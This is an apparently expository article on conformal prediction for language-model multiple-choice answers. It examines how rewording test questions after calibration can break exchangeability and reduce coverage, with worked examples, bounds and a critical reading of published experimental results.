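# Conformal guarantees and paraphrased inputs to language models

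## What does a conformal guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and fixes in advance how often the set will contain the correct one. The user chooses this rate, such as 90%, and the method returns a short list when the model's confidence is high and a longer one when it is low. The rate holds however poor the model is, provided that the questions used to tune the method and the questions that arrive later come from the same source, a condition statisticians define precisely as exchangeability. That condition is in doubt whenever users reword a question. The correct answer stays the same, but the model's probabilities often change, and the set may or may not still contain the correct answer 90% of the time.

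Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of the method in 1998. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace split conformal prediction, now the most widely used variant, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues. Researchers applied the method to language models much later. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, cite applications including a 2023 paper by Bhawesh Kumar and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, work by Victor Quach and colleagues on generated text, and a 2024 method by Jiayuan Su and colleagues for models whose probabilities the user cannot see. Conformal prediction is appealing because a language model's raw probabilities tend to be overconfident, since the model was trained to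 predict the next token rather than to give accurate odds, and the method corrects for this without retraining the model. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the possible answers form a short list.

### From held-out questions to a set of answers

For a language model that answers four-option questions, Xin and colleagues take the raw scores that the model gives to the tokens "A", "B" and so on, and rescale them into probabilities that sum to one. Each probability then yields a nonconformity score, which is high when the answer fits the question badly according to the model. The simplest such score is one minus the answer's probability, so an option with probability 0.55 scores 0.45. It is usually called LAC, after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers" of a 2019 paper by Mauricio Sadinle, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

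The procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates present it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), comes down to four steps:

1. Hold out n questions with known answers. These are the calibration questions.
2. For each of them, compute the true-label score, which is the nonconformity score of the correct answer.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user tolerates, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
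4. For a new question, score every option and return all those at or below the threshold.

The calibration questions must be as new to the model as the later questions will be. A model does unusually well on examples it was trained on, so the true labels of those examples would get low scores. Calibrating on them would set the threshold too low, and the correct answers to later questions would score above it too often.

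Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and α is 0.10. Then (19+1) × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say that score is 0.85. For a new question, the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.10, so their LAC scores are 0.45, 0.78, 0.87 and 0.90. Only the first two scores are at or below 0.85, so the user gets a set of two answers. Equivalently, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

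The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few calibration questions. With eight questions and a 90% target, (8+1) × 0.90 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so the method returns every option for every question. At this target, the method needs at least nine calibration questions before it can exclude any option.

### Why the rate holds

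The new question's true-label score and the 19 calibration scores make 20 numbers. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest). The correct answer enters the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, meaning its rank among all 20 is 18 or lower. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

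For any n and α for which the threshold is finite, and with no two scores equal, the same count gives

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new question, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set. This probability is the coverage. Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 19 calibration questions the two bounds are 90% and 95%. With 3,000, the number Xin and colleagues use, they are 90% and 90.03%.

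This argument requires only that the true-label scores be interchangeable. It does not depend on how the model works internally or on the scores of the wrong options. If the questions are interchangeable, the scores are too, because the same fixed formula turns each question and its answer into a score. The scores could in principle be interchangeable even if the questions are not.

Ties between scores leave the lower bound on coverage intact but can break the upper bound, because every answer that ties with the threshold is included. The effect seems to be large in some of Xin and colleagues' experiments. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions with six options each, made up of the original answers, "I don't know" and "None of the above". On a dialogue benchmark, with no rewording and a 90% target, LAC covered 99.0% of the questions and returned 5.72 options on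 average. Chance does not explain the nine extra points, since the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.8 points with 3,000 calibration and 3,000 test questions. In the same experiment, a score based on the negative logarithm of the same probability covered 90.9% with 3.38 options, although in exact arithmetic it ranks the options just as LAC does. The likely cause is rounding. When the model gives correct answers probabilities close to zero, one minus the probability rounds to exactly 1, so many questions tie at the top score, whereas the logarithm keeps them apart. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores, which breaks such ties.

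### A second score, and the size of the sets

The other standard score is APS, short for adaptive prediction sets, from a 2020 paper by Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès. Its starting point is an ideal case. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, one could go down the options from the most probable and stop once their total reached 90%. Real probabilities are not exactly right, so APS uses the running total as a score and leaves the stopping point to calibration. Writing p(y|x) for the model's probability of answer y to question x, the two definitions are:

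LAC(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x)

APS(x, y) = the sum of p(y′|x) over all answers y′ with p(y′|x) ≥ p(y|x)

The four options in the example have APS scores of 0.55, 0.77, 0.90 and 1.00. The threshold of 0.85 does not apply to these scores, because the APS threshold must be computed from the APS scores of the 19 calibration questions. If that threshold were 0.95, the set would contain the first three options.

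Angelopoulos and Bates say that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of questions too seldom and easy ones too often. APS is meant to even this out. Both scores can produce an empty set when the model is accurate and the threshold is low. With a LAC threshold of 0.40, for example, even the option with probability 0.55 would be excluded. Xin and colleagues return the most probable answer in such cases, which cannot lower coverage because it only adds an answer to an empty set.

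The coverage rate holds for any score, but a bad score produces larger sets. Even random scores would reach 90% coverage, because the sets would include enough randomly chosen options to contain the correct one that often. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Xin and colleagues found an average set of 2.18 options under LAC, at 89.6% coverage, and 5.72 under APS, at 99.7%. Running totals that round to 1 may also contribute to the larger APS sets. An average of 5.72 options out of six meets the guarantee but gives the user almost no information, so coverage figures for conformal methods mean little without the set size.

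### Exchangeability

The rank argument relies on the examples being exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and many introductions assume independence for simplicity, but the method does not require it. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. The variables are exchangeable because swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. They are not independent, because if the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4.

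Drawing without replacement from a finite pool also produces exchangeable data, and this is the case that matters for experiments. A researcher who shuffles a benchmark and splits it into calibration and test questions makes them exchangeable by shuffling. The theorem predicts coverage near the target on such a split, so observing it mostly confirms that the code is correct. In deployment, nobody shuffles next month's questions in with last month's, so exchangeability is an assumption about users that the data can contradict.

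### What the rate leaves open

The 90% is an average over both the new question and the draw of the calibration questions. Anyone who deploys the method has only one calibration set, and coverage with that set can differ from 90%. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution when scores have no ties, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the 19-question example this is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. About one in twelve such calibration sets would give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration questions, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 is enough for most purposes.

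The 90% rate is an average over questions and doesn't apply to any single one. If one kind of question makes up a tenth of the traffic, the correct answer could be lost every time for that kind while the average stayed at 90%. The rank argument also doesn't apply when the new question comes from a different source than the calibration questions. Its true-label score may then tend to land near the top or bottom of the 20, so the threshold of 0.85 no longer guarantees the 90% rate.

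### Rewording and the three experimental settings

Whether a reworded question counts as coming from a different source depends on how, if at all, the calibration questions were reworded. "What is the capital of France?" can become "Which city serves as France's capital?" or many other sentences. The paraphrase distribution, written T(·|x), gives the probability that a given rewriter turns the question x into each possible wording. It depends on the rewriter as well as the question. A doctor and a patient would put the same medical question differently, and so would two language models, or one model under two prompts.

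In the main experiments of Xin and colleagues, the rewriter is a language model. It receives one of seven instruction templates at random and samples its output. If the result is unusable, the program tries a stricter template, then falls back on fixed substitution rules. T consists of all these stages. The theory also assumes that rewording leaves the correct answer unchanged.

Xin and colleagues compare three settings, which they call normal, fully reworded and semi-reworded:

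| Setting | Calibration questions | Test questions | Exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewording | original | original | yes |
| Full rewording | reworded | reworded by the same process | yes |
| Test-only rewording | original | reworded | not in general |

Full rewording keeps the questions exchangeable because each one goes through the same random process, independently of the others. The new wordings may well confuse the model, but they also confuse it on the calibration questions, so the threshold rises with the scores and the prediction sets get larger. The resulting guarantee holds on average over the wordings that one rewriter produces and does not extend to a rewriter that words questions differently.

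Test-only rewording is closer to ordinary use, where a developer calibrates on a clean benchmark and then users or an upstream program phrase the questions in their own way. Here 19 of the 20 scores come from original wordings and one comes from T. Xin and colleagues state that exchangeability fails for LAC and APS, because the distribution of scores built on raw probabilities changes between calibration and testing. They claim exchangeability only for their own score, and only under a further assumption about paraphrases of paraphrases. Without exchangeability, the proof no longer guarantees 90% coverage or any other level. Coverage may still be near or above 90%, but confirming that requires a measurement or an extra assumption.

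## Why can rewording a question break the guarantee?

A language model computes its answer probabilities from tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. Two wordings of the same question are different token sequences, and next-token training doesn't force the model to give them the same answer probabilities. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, treat the resulting differences as a kind of overfitting. The correct answer depends only on what the question means, but the model has partly learned to link answers to particular wordings.

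Cox and colleagues put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5, sampled six answers to each, and used the spread of the answers to measure the model's uncertainty. They then computed the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one (the AUROC). It was 79.0% when all six answers came from one wording and 84.9% when each came from a different paraphrase. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, it rose from 66.8% to 69.6%. Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but AUROC only measures ranking, so it would not show whether a model that is 80% confident is right only 60% of the time. Still, the result means that the spread of answers to a single wording depends partly on that wording.

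Cox and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, drawing 12 answers per trivia question. Using six wordings of each question instead of one raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% in the chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% in the base model. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between the wordings made up 38.0% of the total spread in the chat model and 34.0% in the base model, compared with the 16.7% they give for a model that ignores wording. Fine-tuning may therefore make a model more sensitive to wording, but one pair of old models is weak evidence for that.

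### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Each layer of the network revises this vector, and the final layer converts it into probabilities for the next token. Take two prompts with the same meaning, whose hidden states at some layer are h₀ and h₁, and let y be the correct answer. A first-order approximation gives

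|log p(y|h₁) − log p(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y|h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. If the product were close to zero, the two prompts would give the correct answer almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu found that when Llama-3.2-3B answered school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The steepness fell across the layers, but the product of steepness and distance still rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, they observed pictures of the same class moving closer together through most of the network.

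A large upper bound allows the probabilities to differ but doesn't make them differ. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. This reduction is partly built into the test, because the later layers then start from more similar inputs. The comparison with the image classifier is also loose. Its vectors all had length one, so no distance could exceed 2, and a distance of 70 requires much longer vectors. Hidden states in language models tend to lengthen from layer to layer, and some of the growth in distance may reflect only that.

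The effect also depends on the kind of change. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and replacing one to three words with synonyms moved them least. Changing the order of tokens in a prompt template, the fixed text around a question, had more effect than replacing a single token. A full paraphrase usually changes both the words and their order, so the small effect of synonyms probably doesn't show how much a paraphrase matters. Liu and Chu tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests, as a likely but untested explanation, that models also rely on surface patterns learned in training.

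### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Much of the evidence on wording is about changes in accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Part of the drop could come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning.

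Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such figures often reflect how researchers extract a model's answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. They instead let the model write out its answer and had a second language model judge whether it matched the correct one. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with the conventional method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

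This is a good reason to distrust some benchmark results, but it doesn't remove the problem for conformal prediction. LAC and APS use the option probabilities, which Hua and colleagues consider unreliable. A model could write the same correct answer under two wordings while its probability for the letter "B" fell by half. That fall would be an artefact in a benchmark, but in a conformal method it changes the nonconformity score and can remove an answer from the set. It is unclear how far the 28 points carry over to paraphrased questions, because the templates changed the instructions and the answer format, for example from letters to numbers, while a user who paraphrases a question changes neither.

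Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions kept the same grade throughout. The other seven changed at least once, but average accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses largely cancelled. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions kept the same grade, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

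*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines when models put protection ahead of other consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning and constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording enough to count as a paraphrase. The 262 rewrites that passed caused no statistically reliable shift in average behaviour across the four tested models. This is evidence that recent models' average choices are stable under carefully screened paraphrases, but it doesn't show whether answer probabilities or responses to individual prompts are stable too. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues on questions from the World Values Survey, in which larger models were generally more robust but every model remained sensitive to paraphrasing.

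### How a changed probability removes the correct answer

In the previous section's worked example, the LAC threshold was 0.85, so an option entered the set if its probability was at least 0.15. Now suppose the second option is correct and a user rewords the question.

| Option | Original probability | LAC score | In the set? | Reworded probability | LAC score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
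| First | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| Second (correct) | 0.22 | 0.78 | yes | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.87 | no | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.90 | no | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |

After the rewording, the prediction set shrinks from two answers to one, and that answer is wrong. The smaller set and the rise in top probability from 0.55 to 0.70 make the model look more confident, so someone who sees only the output has no sign that anything went wrong.

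The inequality from Liu and Chu concerns log probabilities, so it makes sense to measure the safety margin on the same scale. The second option started with a margin of log(0.22/0.15), or about 0.38, but the rewording lowered its log probability by log(0.22/0.12), or about 0.61. A correct answer with a probability of 0.90 would have had a margin of 1.79 and would have stayed above the threshold after the same drop. Rewording puts a question at risk when the probability of its correct answer is close to the threshold. On other questions, a model can be quite sensitive to wording without any effect on coverage.

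For the same reason, accuracy and coverage do not necessarily fall together. In the example, the model's top choice was wrong under both wordings, so accuracy was unaffected while the correct answer dropped out of the set. Accuracy can also fall without reducing coverage. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another option overtakes it, the model's top choice becomes wrong, but the correct answer is still well above 0.15, so it stays in the set.

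The choice of score also matters. Under APS, which adds up probabilities starting with the most likely option, the score of the second option rises from 0.77 to 0.82. This is still below the APS threshold of 0.95 assumed in the previous section, so the correct answer stays in the set.

### The coverage identity

What happens to one question can be added up over all of them. Fix the threshold at q. For a randomly chosen question, let S be the true-label score in the original wording and S′ the true-label score after rewording. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the true-label score is at or below q. Writing F(q) for the share of true-label scores at or below q, this gives

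coverage on original questions = P(S ≤ q) = F_original(q)

coverage on reworded questions = P(S′ ≤ q) = F_reworded(q)

loss of coverage = F_original(q) − F_reworded(q)

Questions that the method covers under both wordings count in both terms and cancel out. What remains is

loss of coverage = P(S ≤ q and S′ > q) − P(S > q and S′ ≤ q)

The loss in coverage is exactly the share of questions whose correct answer leaves the set when the question is reworded, minus the share whose correct answer enters it. This holds for any model, score and rewriter. Coverage before rewording, F_original(q), need not equal 90%, since an unlucky draw of calibration questions can put it at 89%. Comparing the two wordings at the same threshold separates the effect of rewording from the luck of the calibration draw.

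Consider 1,000 questions, of which the method covers 900 in their original wording. The table follows them through two different rewriters.

| | Rewriter A | Rewriter B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the original wording | 900 | 900 |
| Correct answer leaves the set | 60 | 45 |
| Correct answer enters the set | 15 | 45 |
| Covered after rewording | 855 | 900 |
| Coverage after rewording | 85.5% | 90.0% |
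| Questions whose status changed | 75 | 90 |

Rewriter A lowers coverage by 4.5 points. Rewriter B leaves it at exactly 90%, although more questions changed status. An organisation that relies on at most one miss in ten therefore has a problem only with A. With either rewriter, a user can ask the same question twice and lose the correct answer the second time. The conformal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an average over questions.

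Sets can change even more than this table suggests, because the identity involves only the scores of correct answers. A rewording can add or remove any number of wrong options without affecting coverage. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, describe how this happens when scores vary between paraphrases or model versions. In their toy example, one candidate's score has mean 1 and variance 1, while another's has mean 0 and variance 1,000. The second candidate is weaker on average but scores higher almost half the time. A conformal method that uses a single draw cannot distinguish a reliably good candidate from a lucky one, so a weak answer may enter the set under one phrasing but not another. Coverage still holds as long as calibration and test scores vary in the same way.

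Comparing each question with its own rewording also measures the change in coverage more precisely. If rewording 1,000 questions removes the correct answer from 60 prediction sets and adds it to 15, coverage falls by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing 1,000 original questions with 1,000 different reworded ones would give a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### A bound on the loss

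The identity requires the two shares at the threshold. A more general statement uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let P be the distribution of true-label scores on original questions and Q the distribution on reworded ones. "The score is at or below q" is one of the events A, so the loss of coverage cannot exceed d(P, Q), whatever q is. Calibration on original questions guarantees at least 1 − α on average for original wordings. For an independent new question that has been reworded, it follows that

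coverage on reworded questions ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

Xin and colleagues use the same property of total variation to analyse their own score. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, gives a more general bound of this type for non-exchangeable data.

The bound can be far from the actual loss. Return to Rewriter A, and sort the 1,000 true-label scores into three bands:

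| True-label score | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | 600 | 500 |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.85 | 300 | 355 |
| Above 0.85 | 100 | 145 |

For distributions over separate bands, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.100 + 0.055 + 0.045)/2 = 0.10. The bound therefore guarantees 80% coverage, while actual coverage is 85.5%. Much of the change occurred below the threshold, where it does not reduce coverage. Finer bands could only increase the distance and lower the guaranteed coverage.

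The bound can be more informative when applied to the distributions of scores than to those of the questions themselves. If the rewriter never produces a sentence that occurs among the original questions, the two distributions of text do not overlap, so their distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The distance between the score distributions can be much smaller, because very different sentences can produce similar scores.

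A tighter version counts only events of the form "the score is at or below t". The largest difference in probability over all cutoffs t is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which never exceeds the total variation distance and is easier to estimate from a sample. It still includes cutoffs that the decision doesn't use. On the dialogue benchmark, Xin and colleagues found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 13.5 points for their score, but a difference of only 2.7 points at the actual threshold.

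Estimating any of these distances requires reworded questions with known answers. A developer with enough of them can count how often the sets contain the correct answer, or recalibrate on them, without needing a bound. The inequality is more useful for explaining why the guarantee weakens gradually as rewording shifts the scores, because a small change in the distribution of true-label scores can cause only a small loss of coverage.

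### Why full rewording is safe, and why coverage can rise

Under full rewording, the calibration questions are reworded too, so the distance is 0 and the bound returns to 1 − α. In the table for Rewriter A, a threshold of 0.85 covers only 855 of the reworded questions, so calibrating on reworded questions would raise the threshold. If it rose to 0.89, the set would again include the second option in the worked example, which has a score of 0.88.

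Xin and colleagues found that, on MMLU with the negative-logarithm score, full rewording increased the average set size from 2.17 to 2.58 options. Coverage stayed close to the target, at 90.4% compared with 89.8% without rewording.

Rewording only the test questions can raise or lower coverage. Coverage rises if more correct answers enter the sets than leave them. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the second option is again correct. Its probability is below the cutoff of 0.15, so it is left out of the set. A rewording that makes the model less confident might change the probabilities to 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and the correct answer would then enter the set. If this happened to 40 of the 1,000 questions while 10 correct answers left their sets, coverage would be 93%.

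Such overcoverage still meets the guarantee of at least 90%, although it can exceed the theorem's upper limit for exchangeable data without ties. Whether it is desirable depends on its cause. A rewriter that makes questions vaguer can flatten the probabilities and add extra options to the sets, while one that makes questions clearer can raise the probability of the correct answer and shrink the sets. On a document-summary benchmark, rewording raised the coverage of Xin and colleagues' score by 2.9 points at a fixed threshold.

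## How much coverage is lost in experiments?

In the experiments of Xin and colleagues, rewording only the test questions lowered coverage by at most 5.5 percentage points when scores were computed from a single wording of each question. Most of the other losses were below three points, and some were small enough to be due to chance. The results are harder to interpret because one of the scores gives strange results on several datasets, and some of the rewordings may have changed what the questions mean.

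### The experiments

Xin and colleagues used seven multiple-choice datasets of 10,000 questions each. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) had prepared five of them for *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*:

- MMLU, with 2,500 general-knowledge questions from each of four subject areas
- CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension on short everyday stories
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene
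- HaluDial, where it picks a reply in a dialogue
- HaluSum, where it picks the best summary of a news article

The other two, MedMCQA and MedQA, contain medical exam questions. HaluDial and HaluSum originally had two options per question, so Ye and colleagues took two more from other questions in the same dataset before adding "I don't know" and "None of the above".

Of each 10,000 questions, 40% were used for training, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. Only Xin and colleagues' own score uses the training questions, to fit its small classifier; the single-wording scores don't need them. The target coverage was 90%. Qwen3-8B was tested on all seven datasets, the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on CosmosQA and HellaSwag, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-small on MMLU. Each prompt included one or two solved examples before the question.

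Besides LAC and APS, the results include a score called "TRON-adapt.", after a 2024 method by Qingni Wang and colleagues. The score is −log(p + 10⁻¹²), where p is the model's probability for an answer and the constant prevents the logarithm of zero. It is not the original TRON algorithm, and it appears below as the negative-log score.

### The losses

The table gives coverage and average set size under split conformal prediction, starting with the largest loss.

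| Model | Dataset | Score | Coverage, original test questions | Coverage, test-only rewording | Change (points) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | negative log | 90.47% | 84.97% | −5.50 | 3.97 → 3.99 |
| Phi-3-small | MMLU | negative log | 90.00% | 87.17% | −2.83 | 5.60 → 5.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | CosmosQA | LAC | 88.90% | 86.13% | −2.77 | 1.49 → 1.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | LAC | 88.97% | 86.50% | −2.47 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
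| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | negative log | 90.17% | 87.73% | −2.44 | 2.46 → 2.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | CosmosQA | negative log | 90.53% | 88.60% | −1.93 | 1.57 → 1.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | CosmosQA | LAC | 89.87% | 88.40% | −1.47 | 1.71 → 1.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | HellaSwag | LAC | 89.40% | 87.97% | −1.43 | 1.28 → 1.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | HaluSum | negative log | 89.53% | 88.70% | −0.83 | 2.57 → 2.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | HellaSwag | LAC | 91.30% | 90.63% | −0.67 | 1.30 → 1.34 |
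| Qwen3-8B | HellaSwag | negative log | 89.80% | 89.23% | −0.57 | 1.67 → 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | LAC | 89.60% | 89.83% | +0.23 | 2.18 → 2.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | HaluDial | negative log | 90.93% | 91.40% | +0.47 | 3.38 → 3.36 |

On MedQA, the share of questions whose set misses the correct answer rose from 9.5% to 15.0%. The average set size barely changed, so monitoring set size alone would not have revealed the problem. With the negative-log score, Qwen3-8B lost an average of 1.5 percentage points of coverage over the seven datasets, and MedQA accounts for about half of that loss.

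Although coverage on MMLU stayed flat, rewording the questions increased the size of Qwen3-8B's prediction sets from an average of 2.18 to 2.54 options at the same threshold. Rewording apparently spread the model's probability over more options, so more of them entered the sets, which kept coverage up. The result also depends on the conformal method. Xin and colleagues repeated the experiment with quasi-conditional conformal prediction, a method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès that lets the threshold vary with the kind of question. Coverage with the negative-log score then fell from 91.03% to 88.77% on MMLU. On MedQA it fell from 90.60% to 85.37%, nearly the same loss as with a single threshold.

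Larger models did not consistently lose less coverage. On CosmosQA, the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 lost 1.9, 1.5 and 2.8 points. One reason size may not help much is that calibration sets the threshold so that about 10% of a model's correct answers fall outside the set. Even a very good model therefore has some correct answers just inside the boundary, and rewording can push those out.

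Some of the larger losses are for sets that were barely useful to begin with. On MMLU, a set containing just the four original options would always cover the correct answer, yet Phi-3-small needed 5.60 options to cover 90%. Its probabilities evidently carry very little information in this set-up, so its loss is weak evidence about how much coverage useful sets lose. The problem is milder on MedQA, where questions have four or five original options and Qwen3-8B's sets held almost four.

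### Which losses exceed chance?

A single coverage figure in these experiments can easily be off by 1.5 points, about twice its standard deviation of 0.8 points. The random selection of calibration questions contributes as much to this variation as that of test questions. Qwen3-32B's coverage of 88.90% on the original CosmosQA questions, 1.1 points below the target, is therefore unremarkable. On the reworded questions, its coverage was 3.9 points below the target, which is 2.8 points lower than on the originals.

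Ye and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they worded calibration and test questions the same way. They tested 11 models on the five general datasets, and the lowest of the 55 coverage figures in their main results was 89.56%. Each figure averages two scores and three prompt formats, which makes it steadier than Xin and colleagues' figures, and one of the scores, APS, tends to cover too much. Even so, 84.97% is far below Ye and colleagues' lowest figure. They also noticed that models were sensitive to prompts, but they averaged over the formats to reduce the effect and did not test a change of wording after calibration.

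Coverage can also fall short without any rewording. *SConU* (2025) reports significant coverage anomalies on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, even among questions from a single subject area. Low coverage on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that rewording caused the loss, unless coverage is also measured on the same questions in their original wording.

Xin and colleagues' design has that baseline. If both runs used the same split, as the published settings indicate, they shared a threshold and test questions, which allows the more precise paired comparison. Its standard error depends on how many questions changed status, meaning the correct answer left or entered the prediction set. Xin and colleagues do not report that number for these runs, but the miss rates limit it, because a question can change status only if the method missed it under one of the wordings. On MedQA,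 the method missed about 286 questions before rewording and 451 after, so at most 737 changed status. The standard error of the change is then at most 0.9 points, and the loss of 5.5 points is six times as large.

By the same worst-case calculation, a loss anywhere in the table is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds about 1.8 points. The losses in the first six rows do. The two losses for Qwen3-14B do not, but they would probably be significant with the real counts. Most questions that are hard in one wording are also hard in the other, so far fewer than the maximum will have changed status. If 5% did, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. The changes on HellaSwag for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on MMLU for Qwen3-8B and on HaluDial could all be noise.

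### Why does LAC sometimes cover 99%?

LAC and the negative-log score rank options identically, so they ought to return almost the same sets. In many of Xin and colleagues' runs, the two scores' coverage agrees to within a few tenths of a point. On fully reworded MMLU questions, however, coverage was 98.83% with 5.62 options per set for LAC, and 90.40% with 2.58 options per set for the negative-log score.

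Rewording does not explain the gap, because LAC also covered about 99% of the original questions in HaluDial, MedMCQA and MedQA, with sets of 5.6 to 5.8 options. Xin and colleagues even report different coverage for what should be the same measurement. For fully reworded CosmosQA questions, they give LAC's coverage as 90.47% in one column of a comparison and 98.87% in the other three. The columns differ only in the hidden states that feed the classifier for their own score, and LAC uses neither the classifier nor the hidden states. For original MedMCQA questions, they report 99.03% in one experiment and 89.42% in another that used a different paraphrase generator, which should not affect LAC's results on questions that were not reworded.

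The most likely explanation is still numerical saturation, in which scores round to exactly 1. With 32-bit numbers, LAC scores round to 1 when p falls below about 0.00000003. If the threshold also rounds to 1, every set includes all six options. APS produced this result on the original HaluDial questions, with 100.00% coverage and 6.00 options per set.

LAC fell slightly short of that on the same questions, with 99.00% coverage and an average of 5.72 options, so exact ties at 1 cannot fully explain the result. Near-ties might. Xin and colleagues computed the split-conformal threshold by running the software for quasi-conditional prediction with one constant threshold, which solves an optimisation problem numerically instead of sorting the scores. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.999999 and the software returns 0.9999999. Every option with a probability between one in ten million and one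 in a million then enters the set by mistake. On the negative-log scale, those options have scores between 13.8 and 16.1, so a numerical error of the same size would make no practical difference.

Both mechanisms are inferences from the published figures. Sorting the scores in higher precision and recomputing the threshold would show whether either is right.

LAC cannot measure the effect of rewording on datasets where it saturates. On MedQA, where the negative-log score lost the most coverage, LAC's coverage fell only from 98.97% to 98.73%, because sets averaging 5.8 of the six options almost always include the correct answer. Averaging across datasets can also hide losses. Xin and colleagues report a mean coverage of 91.4% for raw single-wording probabilities under test-only rewording, over the five general datasets and three random seeds. This is above the target, probably because LAC's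 99% on HaluDial offsets losses elsewhere. The table above uses LAC only where its coverage on original questions was close to 90%.

### Are the rewordings paraphrases?

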